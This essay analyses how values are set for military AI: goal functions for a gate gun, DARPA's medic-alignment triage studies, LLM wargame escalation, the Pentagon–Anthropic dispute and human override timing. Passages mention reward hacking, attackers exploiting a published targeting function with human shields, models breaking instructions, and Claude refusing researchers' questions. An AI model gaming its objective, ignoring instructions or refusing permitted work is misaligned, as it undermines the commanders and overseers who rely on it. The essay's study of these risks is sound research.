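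These results are about design features, and converting them into weights would be a mistake. The researchers offered video recordings to provide accountability, but many participants chose them to settle factual disputes or improve the drone. A programmer who read the 40% as support for accountability would have misunderstood those participants. Because participants had to stay within a budget, someone who left out human assistance may still have valued it but wanted something else more.

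Preferences can also change while they are being elicited. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, organised two panels of experts from military operations, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry. Discussing values changed how acceptable the panellists found the alternatives. Their later views may be better, but a weight taken before the discussion would differ from one taken after it.

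### Augmented utilitarianism

Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for everyone's wellbeing. A goal function that scores only the final situation similarly evaluates actions by their results, and it leaves out much that people care about. For example, if the function records only that a driver died, it must give the same score whether he died because the gun fired or because he swerved into a barrier.

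Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester introduced an alternative in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). They were worried about "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that nobody intended, so they proposed scoring the whole event instead of only its result. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), they replace the classical $U(s')$ with $U_x(s,a,s')$, which depends on the starting situation, the action and the result, as judged by a particular person, $x$.

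Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, call augmented utilitarianism descriptive. Despite its name, it does not claim that people ought to maximise welfare. It offers an empty structure for society to fill in, with places for the person judging, the agent, the action and whoever is acted on. For example, someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can include that view under the action, while someone who cares only about consequences can leave the action blank.

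To combine many people's views, Aliman and Kester propose a sum of this form:

$$V(s,a,s')=\sum_{n}\sum_{i}w_{n,i}\,f_{n,i}(C_i)$$

Here $V$ is the combined score for society, and each $C_i$ is a group of related measurements, such as those concerning harm to civilians. Person $n$ chooses a curve, $f_{n,i}$, for how the score changes with each group of measurements, and gives the groups weights $w_{n,i}$ that add up to 1. The procedure resembles an election in which voters can split their vote. People must agree on which measurements are acceptable, how to add up the votes and how to judge the outcome, but not on the weights. Aliman and Kester propose repeating the procedure regularly as morals change, and they allow a panel of experts to take the public's place.

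They also suggest testing a function by showing people simulated events and recording how pleasant or unpleasant they feel from moment to moment. This seems a poor test for weapons, because a justified shot at the gate would be horrible to watch, and a simulation that ended before the bomb went off could make holding fire feel better than it was.

### Values without a common scale

In a weighted sum, enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. The soldiers facing gunmen on an apartment roof may not agree. If theirs is the kind of choice Kozlovski describes, slightly improving one option does not settle which to take. A goal function cannot represent such a choice. With a weight of 5, the gate gun holds fire at a probability of 0.43 and fires at 0.44, so a difference of 0.01 is enough to change the decision.

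Defenders of goal functions can reply that commanders already make such choices, and that a hidden trade-off is no better than a written one. They are partly right, because the soldiers must do something about the building, and a written weight lets others criticise their reasoning. But a choice in one case does not commit anyone to an exchange rate for all later cases. Some participants in the vehicle study were unsure whether they would give the same answers again. A function can still be useful if it shows the commander which options are close and leaves the choice open, but this gives up the speed that makes goal functions attractive for weapons.

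### Mistakes that a search can find

A person following slightly wrong weights will often notice when they lead to an absurd plan, but a machine that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to find the ones where the weights are most wrong. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) treats harmful side effects and "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted) as new versions of some of utilitarianism's oldest problems.

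In the vehicle study's initial weights for severe cases, for example, even a minor traffic infraction, such as briefly crossing into a bus lane, scored −1.71. Suppose a car can either stay within the law and kill someone, or cut into the bus lane and severely injure them. The legal option scores −0.70, while the illegal one scores 0.45 − 1.71, or −1.26. Both outcomes count as severe harm, so the first stage of the function does not separate them, and the car takes the legal option, killing the person, because it scores higher.

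Participants almost certainly did not want this. All of them said that physical harm should always count, but only 13% said the same of legality. The likely cause is that many of the estimated weights were strongly correlated, so it was impossible to tell from the data which attribute had driven a choice. One weight can then be too large and another too small while the predictions stay about as accurate. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged the most strongly correlated ones and report that the remaining weights had the expected signs, but the sizes of those weights could still be wrong.

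Engineers can reduce the danger by testing the function in simulation, putting hard limits around it and correcting weights that produce strange plans. The remaining danger depends on how many options the machine has. The gate gun can only fire or hold fire, so it has few ways to exploit flaws in the function. A planner that chooses routes, weapons and timing for a whole mission has far more ways to score well with a bad plan. For instance, if its function counts only the civilians that sensors detect, it will underestimate the civilian harm from attacks in places where the sensors see poorly.

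### Eckersley's impossibility argument

Better weights would not help if no function could be right. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from results in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people living better or worse lives. Ranking outcomes by total welfare, for example, implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. Most people find this unacceptable, but the alternatives also have unacceptable implications. Philosophers have proved that no ordering of outcomes satisfies all of a short list of strong moral intuitions.

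Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, including autonomous weapons, should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He then turns the impossibility theorems into uncertainty theorems, which set a minimum on how uncertain a system should be about its objectives.

The function can allow for such uncertainty by leaving some pairs of options unranked. Suppose a legislature agrees only that the weight on civilian lives lies between 1 and 5. Below a probability of 0.12, holding fire is better at every weight in that range. Above 0.43, firing is better at every weight. In between, the function does not rank the options and the machine has to ask a person. This represents the disagreement accurately, and it works for a targeting cell with an hour to spare. At the gate nobody has time to answer, so the gun needs a default, and choosing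 one means ranking the two options.

Aliman and Kester agree that ordinary utilitarian functions are unsafe in high-stakes systems, but argue that the theorems do not apply to their own functions because the theorems concern only orderings of outcomes. This argument is only partly convincing, because if the action, the starting situation and the person judging are held fixed, their function still ranks the possible outcomes, and the same conflicts can arise within that ranking.

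The theorems matter most for military decisions that affect how many people will ever live and how well they live, as a plan for a long war might. The gate gun's choice mostly concerns people who already exist, and its function is much more likely to go wrong because of a bad estimate of $p$ than because of the problems the theorems describe.

### Whose weights, and who can read them

Under the TNO proposal, the legislature of the state that deploys the weapon sets the ethical weights. The drivers at the gate may have no vote in electing that legislature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control leaves open whose reasons a system should follow, but no one can add up the weights in a goal function without first settling that question.

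The answer can affect who gets shot. Suppose that soldiers' relatives each put 0.8 of their weight on soldiers' lives and 0.2 on civilians', and that local villagers do the reverse. If there are as many relatives as villagers, a civilian life counts the same as a soldier's, and the gun fires above a probability of 0.12. If there are five villagers for every relative, a civilian life counts 2.3 times as much as a soldier's, and the threshold rises to 0.25.

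Boshuijzen-van Burken appeals to the Martens Clause to argue that the design of defence systems should include society's values. In cases that treaties do not cover, this provision of humanitarian law still protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Public conscience presumably extends beyond one electorate. It can also conflict with the law. Participants in the vehicle study favoured younger victims over older ones, a preference that German law prohibits, as Gros and colleagues note. *Goodness behind a wheel* cites proposals to combine lay intuitions with expert judgement when setting the ethics of vehicles. Experts could at least remove preferences that the law forbids.

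Elands and colleagues want states to publish the ethical goal function so that campaign groups, allies and courts can inspect it, but an enemy could then inspect it too. With $b$ expected bystander deaths, the gate gun fires only when $p$ exceeds $w(b+1)/(10+w)$. If $w$ is 5, attackers could raise that threshold to 1 by surrounding their car with enough people to bring $b$ to 2, and the gun would never fire.

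Aliman and Kester distinguish this kind of attack, which exploits the function, from one that fools the sensors. They propose putting more morally relevant information into the function so that it has fewer gaps. That might help against attackers who use human shields, since the function could take account of who put the civilians there. But it would also make the function harder for citizens to read, and giving the shields too little weight would gravely wrong them. Keeping the function secret is not a complete defence either, because attackers can learn about it by watching when the gun fires. Attackers can also use shields against human commanders, although a commander's reaction is harder to predict.

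Elands and colleagues suggest using blockchain, a tamper-resistant way of keeping records, to protect the function from interference. This could stop an enemy from changing the weights but not from reading them.

### Answering for an override

The proposal lets people veto or abort the machine's plan, but anyone who overrides a plan derived from the goal functions will be accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to the courts.

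There is a reasonable case for this. Without it, a commander could set aside the legislature's values whenever they were inconvenient, and publishing the function would achieve little. Commanders already answer for unlawful uses of force. Elands and colleagues also hope that settling dilemmas in advance will relieve commanders of an inordinate moral burden, which they think can make commanders overcautious.

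The rule would put guards at more legal risk for overriding the machine than for agreeing with it. Suppose the machine estimates a 50% chance that a car is part of an attack, but the guard sees a terrified father at the wheel. If the guard blocks the shot and the car explodes, killing ten soldiers, the guard has overridden a lawful plan. But a guard who lets the gun fire has followed a function that parliament approved, even if a family dies. A guard who thinks about the court case will therefore let the gun fire, even with good reason to doubt the machine. This legal incentive would add to the automation bias that guards are already prone to.

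The rule also wrongly assumes that a guard who departs from the plan is departing from the legislature's values, when often the guard will be upholding them. The guard may agree entirely with the weight on civilian lives but think that the machine has the wrong probability. Elands and colleagues mention aborting when a faulty system departs from its goal function, but a classifier can be badly wrong about one car even when no component has failed. The duty of precaution includes calling off a mistaken attack, and a guard should not have to fear doing so.

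A fairer rule would require reasons from anyone who approves or stops a strike, and would judge both on what they could have known at the time. It could also require less justification for holding fire than for firing against the machine's advice. Neither change would help a person who has no time to use the veto. Aliman and Kester warn that someone who takes too long to understand a machine's explanation may act only after the harm is done. In the gate case, the commander makes the real decision beforehand, by approving the weights and the target zone.

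### What researchers have tested since 2019

Elands and colleagues wrote that their claims "remain to be validated" and announced choice experiments for the following year. The vehicle study, the clearest result of this line of work, shows that researchers can estimate a goal function from people's choices and that the function predicts similar choices better than guessing. It does not show that people would accept the behaviour of a vehicle guided by the function. Gros and colleagues give testing this as their next step, using simulations that show participants both the decision and the reasons for it.

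Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, also at TNO, have developed workshops in which the people affected by a system identify and specify its values. They used a healthcare application for chronic lung disease as their case. The method might also work at a military base, but patients and designers largely want the same thing from a health app, whereas the values given to a gate gun determine how much risk soldiers and passing drivers each bear.

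The Australian study did include questions about weapons, but it produced no goal function. None of these three studies tested the central military claims that a goal function would lead to better decisions than a commander with rules of engagement would make, that commanders would find it a relief, and that public scrutiny would improve the weights.

An exercise could test the first of these. Officers and a goal function would evaluate the same simulated vehicles, including some with misleading sensor readings, and a separate panel would assess the decisions without knowing who or what had made them. Some officers could work under the rule on overrides and others without it. If those under the rule stopped fewer of the wrongful shots, this would show that the rule deters officers from overriding.

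## Values set in language models

Someone must assign a numerical weight to a civilian life before a goal function can run. A language model can take its values in ordinary words, such as an instruction to protect civilians even when that takes longer, so nobody has to state a weight. The model still makes the trade-off, but it does so through billions of parameters, and nobody can look up the weight in them.

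The quickest way to give a model values is to write them in the prompt. Most systems put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. An army could use the system prompt of a triage assistant to say that the most urgent patients come first, whichever side they fought on. An officer can read that instruction and change it within a minute, but it only makes some answers more likely than others. Nothing forces the model to follow it, whereas Arkin's ethical governor tests every proposed attack against its constraints.

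Training has a more lasting effect on a model's values than prompting does. The supplier writes down principles, or collects people's judgements of sample answers, and adjusts the model's parameters until its answers fit them. The resulting tendencies persist under most prompts, and a customer who rents the model usually can't inspect or remove them.

Suppliers also set usage terms, the part of the contract that governs what customers may do with the model. Because these terms bind only people, a ban on autonomous weapons does not itself stop the model from choosing a target. The supplier has to enforce the ban by training the model to refuse, filtering requests or ending the contract. Prompts, training and terms can also conflict. For example, an army's prompt might tell a model to answer a medical officer's questions about nerve agents, while the model's training makes it refuse and the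 contract does not cover the subject.

### Measuring how a medic decides

DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to give a model the values of particular people. DARPA (2022) announced it for situations such as battlefield triage, where two experienced leaders may reasonably choose differently. Engineers normally test a system by comparing its outputs with the right answers, but these situations have none.

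DARPA's call for proposals *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022) suggests comparing the system's decisions with those of trusted people. Its long-term aim is software that makes such decisions with no person involved at the time. In one example, a trauma surgeon who commands a combat hospital tunes a program to decide as the surgeon would, and is probably responsible for what it then does. DARPA rejects the fixed objective functions used in self-driving cars for this purpose, because rules of engagement and a commander's intent can change within a single operation.

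The method starts with decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how a person decides, such as risk aversion. Researchers give a few trusted medics a series of hard choices and use the answers to rate each medic on every attribute. They rate the program the same way, using its answers to the same questions. An alignment score from 0 to 1 then measures how close the program's ratings are to those of the group or of one chosen medic.

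In the last step, medical staff see decisions by the tuned program, an untuned version and a human expert, without knowing which is which, and say whom they would let decide. DARPA wanted them to prefer the tuned program to the untuned one 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second. It also wanted the alignment score to correlate with their trust ratings, at 0.3 initially and 0.5 later.

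The trusted group might have only three to five people, and DARPA imagines software spreading their way of making decisions across the entire force. Whoever picks those people therefore chooses the values, even if the measurement that follows is flawless.

### Steering a model towards an attribute

Kitware, a US software company, built some of the programme's models. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), written by Kitware staff and two partner companies, describes an early experiment that is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: fairness, risk aversion, sticking to protocol, continuing to treat current patients, favouring patients with more moral merit, and saving the most people. Each scenario offered choices that showed a high or low level of an attribute.

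To steer a model towards high fairness, the researchers defined fairness in the system prompt and told the model to show a lot of it. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they also sampled five answers under this prompt and five under a low-fairness prompt. They counted each high-fairness answer as a vote for the choice it gave and each low-fairness answer as a vote against, then took the choice with the highest net total.

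Suppose the high-fairness prompt produces three answers for patient A and two for patient B, while the low-fairness prompt produces four for A and one for B. Patient A scores 3 − 4 = −1 and B scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the system treats B. The subtraction corrects for a general leaning towards A that had nothing to do with fairness. However, most of the answers to the high-fairness prompt favoured A, so the decision to treat B would be hard to explain to A.

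Hu and colleagues scored each model by combining its accuracy on high targets, $H$, with its accuracy on low targets, $L$:

$$F_1=\frac{2HL}{H+L}$$

A model that always made the fair choice would score 100% on high-fairness targets, 0% on low ones and 0 overall, so the overall score is a strict test of whether a model can be steered towards both high and low targets. Averaged over the attributes, Meta's Llama 2 13B scored 43.8 without steering, 74.7 with the prompt, and 84.3 with the prompt and the vote. Falcon 7B stayed near 42 in all three conditions. The researchers speculate that Falcon encoded system prompts differently, so the same written values may have little effect if an army changes its model.

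The test had weaknesses. Only three scenarios covered protocol, and the writers meant the labels to be obvious, which real triage choices seldom are. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports frequent errors in the set and presents a revised version, expanded to 200 human-checked scenarios.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the original 62 scenarios, steering them with prompts alone. Prompting raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. An unsteered model scores about 50% whatever its values, because it gives the same answer to a two-way choice whether the target is high or low, and so matches one target and misses the other. Size made little difference, since a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters did as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. The most accurate models were two versions of Kaleido, which estimates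 how relevant a value is to a choice and whether it favours that choice. They scored 81% and 83%, but both got only 50% on fairness.

Telling a model which social group someone belonged to worked much worse. When Ravichandran and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama to answer opinion surveys as a person with a high income, its accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. An army could make a similar mistake if it described a medic to a model by rank and background instead of measuring how the medic decides.

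In one example of successful steering, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. The unsteered model treats the thief first. With moral merit set to high, the model treats the other person first and cites that person's greater merit. Ranking the wounded by merit could be illegal on a battlefield. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, and Additional Protocol I rules out any non-medical distinction between the wounded. A perfect alignment score would not reveal the problem, because it measures only the distance from the target.

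### Scoring the options first

Later versions separate judging the options from choosing between them. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a language model scores each option on each attribute, and a separate regression step makes the recommendation. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) applies a related technique, few-shot comparative regression, in which the model sees a few scored examples and then scores the options against one another. A simple way to choose is to take the option $a$ with the smallest distance from the medic's own profile:

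$$d(a)=\sum_k\bigl(s_k(a)-t_k\bigr)^2$$

Here $s_k(a)$ is option $a$'s score on attribute $k$, and $t_k$ is the medic's position on that attribute. In a hypothetical case, a soldier from the medic's unit and a bystander hurt while shielding others have similar injuries. The model scores treating the soldier at 0.9 for loyalty to one's unit and 0.5 for rewarding merit. It scores treating the bystander at 0.1 for loyalty and 0.9 for merit.

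| | Medic with loyalty 0.8, merit 0.3 | Medic with loyalty 0.2, merit 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance if the soldier goes first | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Distance if the bystander goes first | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Given the same facts, the program picks treating the soldier first when matching one medic's habits and the bystander first when matching the other's. This resembles a goal function, except that the program picks the option closest to a person's habits rather than the one with the highest total. Its advantage over a bare prompt is that a reviewer can see the scores and object to any of them. A language model still produces the scores, so the reviewer also has to check that they are sensible.

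### Trials with military medics

The US trial used four attributes: favouring patients by merit, favouring one's own unit, protecting one's own safety, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report recruiting 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics, and analysing data from 64. Participants first answered questions that measured the four attributes. They then saw decisions by programs tuned close to their answers, tuned far from them, or not tuned at all, and rated how much to trust each program.

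Participants tended to trust a program more when it was more closely aligned with them, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the programs matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Both correlations fall short of even DARPA's first-phase target of 0.3, though the comparison is rough because DARPA's targets used a different correlation measure.

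The delegation result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between an aligned program and an untuned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because people can consistently prefer one program while trusting it only slightly more. People who have just said whom they would treat first will also, unsurprisingly, prefer a program that makes the same choices. The result suggests that the researchers measured something real about how medics decide. It does not establish that the medics would let the program act, because they had to choose between two programs and could not choose a colleague instead.

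McVay and colleagues also ran a freer triage exercise in virtual reality, and report that the attributes predicted whom participants treated, tagged and evacuated. Their slides do not give the size of these effects.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists merit, loyalty to people from a similar military background, and patients' likely quality and length of life among the factors under study. Participants made choices at a desk and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" who was close to or far from them, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

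Hiding this was a good way to separate the effect of shared values from people's feelings about machines, but it means the trials cannot show whether medics would delegate to something they know is a machine, which is what the armed forces would be asking them to do. Dstl has published no figures. It says that greater confidence in delegating could get more people treated sooner, but that would follow only if the confidence was justified.

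### Shared values and deserved trust

A medic who sees a program choose the same patient they would have chosen may assume that it did so for the same reason. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied advisers' decisions and reasons separately. They measured the values of 121 adults in the US and UK with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Of the three AI advisers that replied, one recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons from a competing value, one reasoned from the participant's values to the opposite decision, and one matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons.

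When participants chose an adviser to consult, they picked the one with matching reasons but the opposite decision 40% of the time, more often than either of the other two. That preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. More participants rejected every adviser as the role grew, with 12% refusing to consult any of them and 38% refusing to let any act on their behalf, even though one adviser matched them on both reasons and decision.

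The 40% figure should be treated with some caution because the researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values achievement may still go to the birthday party, so the "opposite" advice was sometimes what the participant wanted. The answers also had no life-or-death consequences. But the rise in refusals suggests that the US medics' 85% would have been lower if they had been free to reject both programs. The preference for matching reasons also matters to an army, because a program that picks the right patient for the wrong reason may pick the wrong one in the next case. Asking the program for its reasons is only a partial check, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

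Shared values are also only part of what makes delegation sensible. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, weigh them against the accuracy of the system's beliefs and its reach, meaning the options open to it. They first ask when a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision. That requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[u(B(A))\bigr]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[u(a)\bigr]$$

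for every set of options $A$ and every option $a$ in it. Here $\pi$ stands for the person's beliefs, $u$ for the person's values and $B(A)$ for the option that the system would choose. The inequality says that the person expects the system's choice to be at least as good as any choice the person could make alone.

Their theorem shows that handing over every decision takes near-perfect alignment. Suppose the person learned exactly what the system believes and values. The system would have to share every preference the person then had between two options. If they still disagreed about even one pair, there would be some decision the person would do better to make alone.

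Handing over one kind of decision requires much less agreement in values. In an invented example, a tired medic correctly judges who needs surgery first in 70 of 100 cases, and a program does so in 90. The program also favours its own side in $k$ of those cases, and the medic thinks that each of these cancels out one correct judgement. The medic should therefore use the program if $90-k$ is more than 70, which allows up to 19 biased decisions. A program that shared all the medic's values but was right in only 60 cases would not be worth using.

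The theorem assumes that both parties consistently maximise expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true of people or neural networks. They argue that less consistent systems would make the problem harder. It also gets harder as a system's reach grows, because different decisions come up. If a triage program lets one medic handle forty casualties, its record with five may not be a good guide to how it will perform.

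None of this evidence shows whether shared values lead medics to trust a program more than its competence justifies. In its call for proposals, DARPA says it is more interested in human attributes than in technical measures such as error rates, and neither trial's published account describes an aligned program that made medical mistakes. Such a program would be the most useful condition to add. Matching values would be harmful if medics delegated to a program that shared their values but missed internal bleeding, and rejected a more accurate one that ranked patients differently.

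The programme has since moved to cybersecurity, where Kitware describes a conflict between keeping data secret, keeping it intact and keeping systems running. On Herrmann and colleagues' account, trust that software has earned in triage would not carry over to cybersecurity, and researchers would have to measure its values and competence again.

### What models do without instructions

No prompt covers every situation, and in those it leaves out, a model relies on tendencies from its training. Chen and colleagues' triage tests show how strong these tendencies can be. When GPT-4 answered without reasoning first, its choices matched high targets 85.5% of the time and low targets 14.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the target had made no difference. Chen and colleagues got better results by having a model list the options and relevant facts, give each fact a weight and pick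 the option with the highest total. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on low targets from 22% to 68% and slightly improved accuracy on high ones.

In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues used simulated crises to test defaults that matter more to a general staff. They gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action when advising China or Russia than when advising the US or Britain, a difference that an officer could not notice by reading one recommendation at a time.

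In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to give in. These results are alarming, but they are weak evidence about what a model would advise in a real crisis, because the game offered nuclear options as moves, the opponents were also models, and a model playing a leader may draw on how such games and stories usually go. Both studies suggest that models' default behaviour differs between suppliers and can change with each new version. An army that replaces its model may therefore get more aggressive advice even though nobody has changed its orders.

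In tests, language models sometimes break clear instructions, so a limit in the prompt would give a military user little protection unless other software also enforced it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over how the US Department of Defense could use Anthropic's Claude models reached the courts in 2026. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but the two sides then failed to agree on terms of use. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic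 mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This restricted the military's use of Claude and its contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court, with opposite results.

In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law, which covers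 manipulation by "any person", does not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law requires hostile intent.

The government's case rests on the state's responsibility for its operations, both to voters and under the laws of war. A commander who has planned around a model also needs it to work. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the court's majority found this fear reasonable.

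The ruling also covers values that a supplier trains into a model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's conclusion that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. On this reasoning, deleting the two limits from the contract might not have been enough, because Claude would still be trained to refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model.

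Anthropic's case is partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a developer is well placed to know how its product fails. The phrase "all lawful purposes" also protects only as far as the law does, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's petition for a rehearing, in which it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.

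NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic could reply that the limits would then not restrict anything the Pentagon plans to do. The Pentagon could answer that nobody can foresee every mission, and that it does not want to argue with a company during one about what counts as "fully autonomous".

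On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld is in force, and a permanent injunction blocks the other.

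The courts are deciding what the Secretary may exclude, which is a narrower question than who should set a military model's values. It is reasonable for a supplier to refuse to sell a model for some uses and for a state to buy a different one. The designation goes further, because it also restricts what other contractors may use. The state has the better claim to set the values of a model its armed forces deploy, since its commanders must answer for the results and meaningful human control requires the system to respond to their reasons.

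A supplier's limit need not undermine that control if commanders know about it. They can plan around a refusal they have tested beforehand, much as they can plan around a gun that physically cannot turn towards the market. A refusal that first appears in the middle of a mission is far more dangerous, whether it comes from a contract or from training. Contracts could prevent many such surprises by listing what the model will refuse, letting the armed forces test it before deployment and barring changes during an operation. They would not settle whether a language model should ever control a fully autonomous weapon. Under the TNO proposal, a legislature would decide that, and Congress could do so by writing the limit into law.

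## Stopping or changing a system during an operation

People may need to correct a system while it is running, even after it has been trained and tested. They can approve or veto its plans, abort an action that has begun, take over the controls, or change how much the system does by itself. Software can also monitor the system and switch it to a safe state when it gets too close to a stated limit.

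Heijnen and colleagues group methods of control by response time: under ten seconds, ten seconds to a day, and more than a day. The fastest group includes remote takeover and changes to the level of automation. The middle group includes planning a mission jointly with the machine and calling a "play", a ready-made routine such as searching an area. The slowest group includes fences, legal restrictions and soldiers' training. The response time starts when a person acts, so it excludes the time they need to notice and understand a problem, which may be much longer.

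The table gives typical response times, though the real ones depend on the operation.

| Method | Who acts | Signal | Response time | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Commander or operator | A proposed action and its explanation | Seconds to a day | The action does not start |
| Veto | Commander or operator | Notice of what the machine is about to do | Seconds to a day | The machine goes ahead, unless it needs a live link to act |
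| Abort | Commander or operator | New information after the action has begun | Under ten seconds | The action continues |
| Takeover | Remote operator | An alert, or something odd on the video | Under ten seconds | Takeover is impossible, and the machine follows its last orders or a preset fallback |
| Change in automation | Operator or software | Workload, or a change in the situation | Under ten seconds | The last setting usually stays in force |
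| Run-time check | Software | A measurement close to a stated limit | Usually under a second | The check still works if it runs on the machine and needs no outside data |

### Approval, veto and abort

Approval and veto differ in what the machine does if the person does nothing, though both can give the person the same information and time. If the guard at the gate is distracted or an enemy jams the link to the gun, a gun that needs approval holds its fire, while one that is only subject to a veto shoots. Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and veto "human on the loop".

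A designer can make a veto safer by having the guard's console send the gun a signal every second and having the gun hold its fire if the signal stops. But an attacker could then jam the signal to disable the gun before driving a bomb at the gate. The designer has to decide whether it would be worse for the gun to fire when the guard can't veto it or to hold its fire during an attack.

An abort is useful only while it can still change the outcome. The current version of the Tomahawk cruise missile can receive a new target in flight, which may give an operator many minutes to act on a report of children at the original target. The gate gun's bullets reach a car 60 metres away in less than a tenth of a second, so an abort could cut a burst short but could not undo the first shot. People may also hesitate to use a veto or an abort if they alone would be held responsible for overriding the machine.

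### Ten seconds at the gate

Suppose a car approaches the gate at a steady 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour), and the cameras first see it 150 metres away. It will arrive in 150 ÷ 15 = 10 seconds. With invented figures, the guard's time might go as follows:

| Step | Seconds | Car's distance from the gate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier detects a possible attack | 2.0 | 120 m |
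| The guard reads a one-line explanation | 3.0 | 75 m |
| The guard decides | 2.0 | 45 m |
| The gun aims and fires | 1.5 | 22.5 m |

This leaves 1.5 seconds, but a large bomb 22.5 metres from the gate could still kill people in the buildings behind it. If the gun has to fire before the car comes within 60 metres, the whole sequence must fit into the 6 seconds the car takes to cover the first 90 metres. The sequence takes 8.5 seconds, but skipping the explanation cuts it to 5.5, which leaves half a second to spare.

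Even that estimate is optimistic, because the attackers in this scenario accelerate as they approach. If the car gains 3 metres a second every second, it covers those 90 metres in about 4.2 seconds, and the guard is too late even without reading anything.

Replacing approval with a veto would change only what happens if the guard runs out of time, not how much time the guard has. At the steady speed, the gun has to start aiming 4.5 seconds after the cameras first detect the car, and the classifier takes 2 of those seconds. That leaves the guard 2.5 seconds to approve or block the shot, which is enough for a quick decision but not for reading the explanation first.

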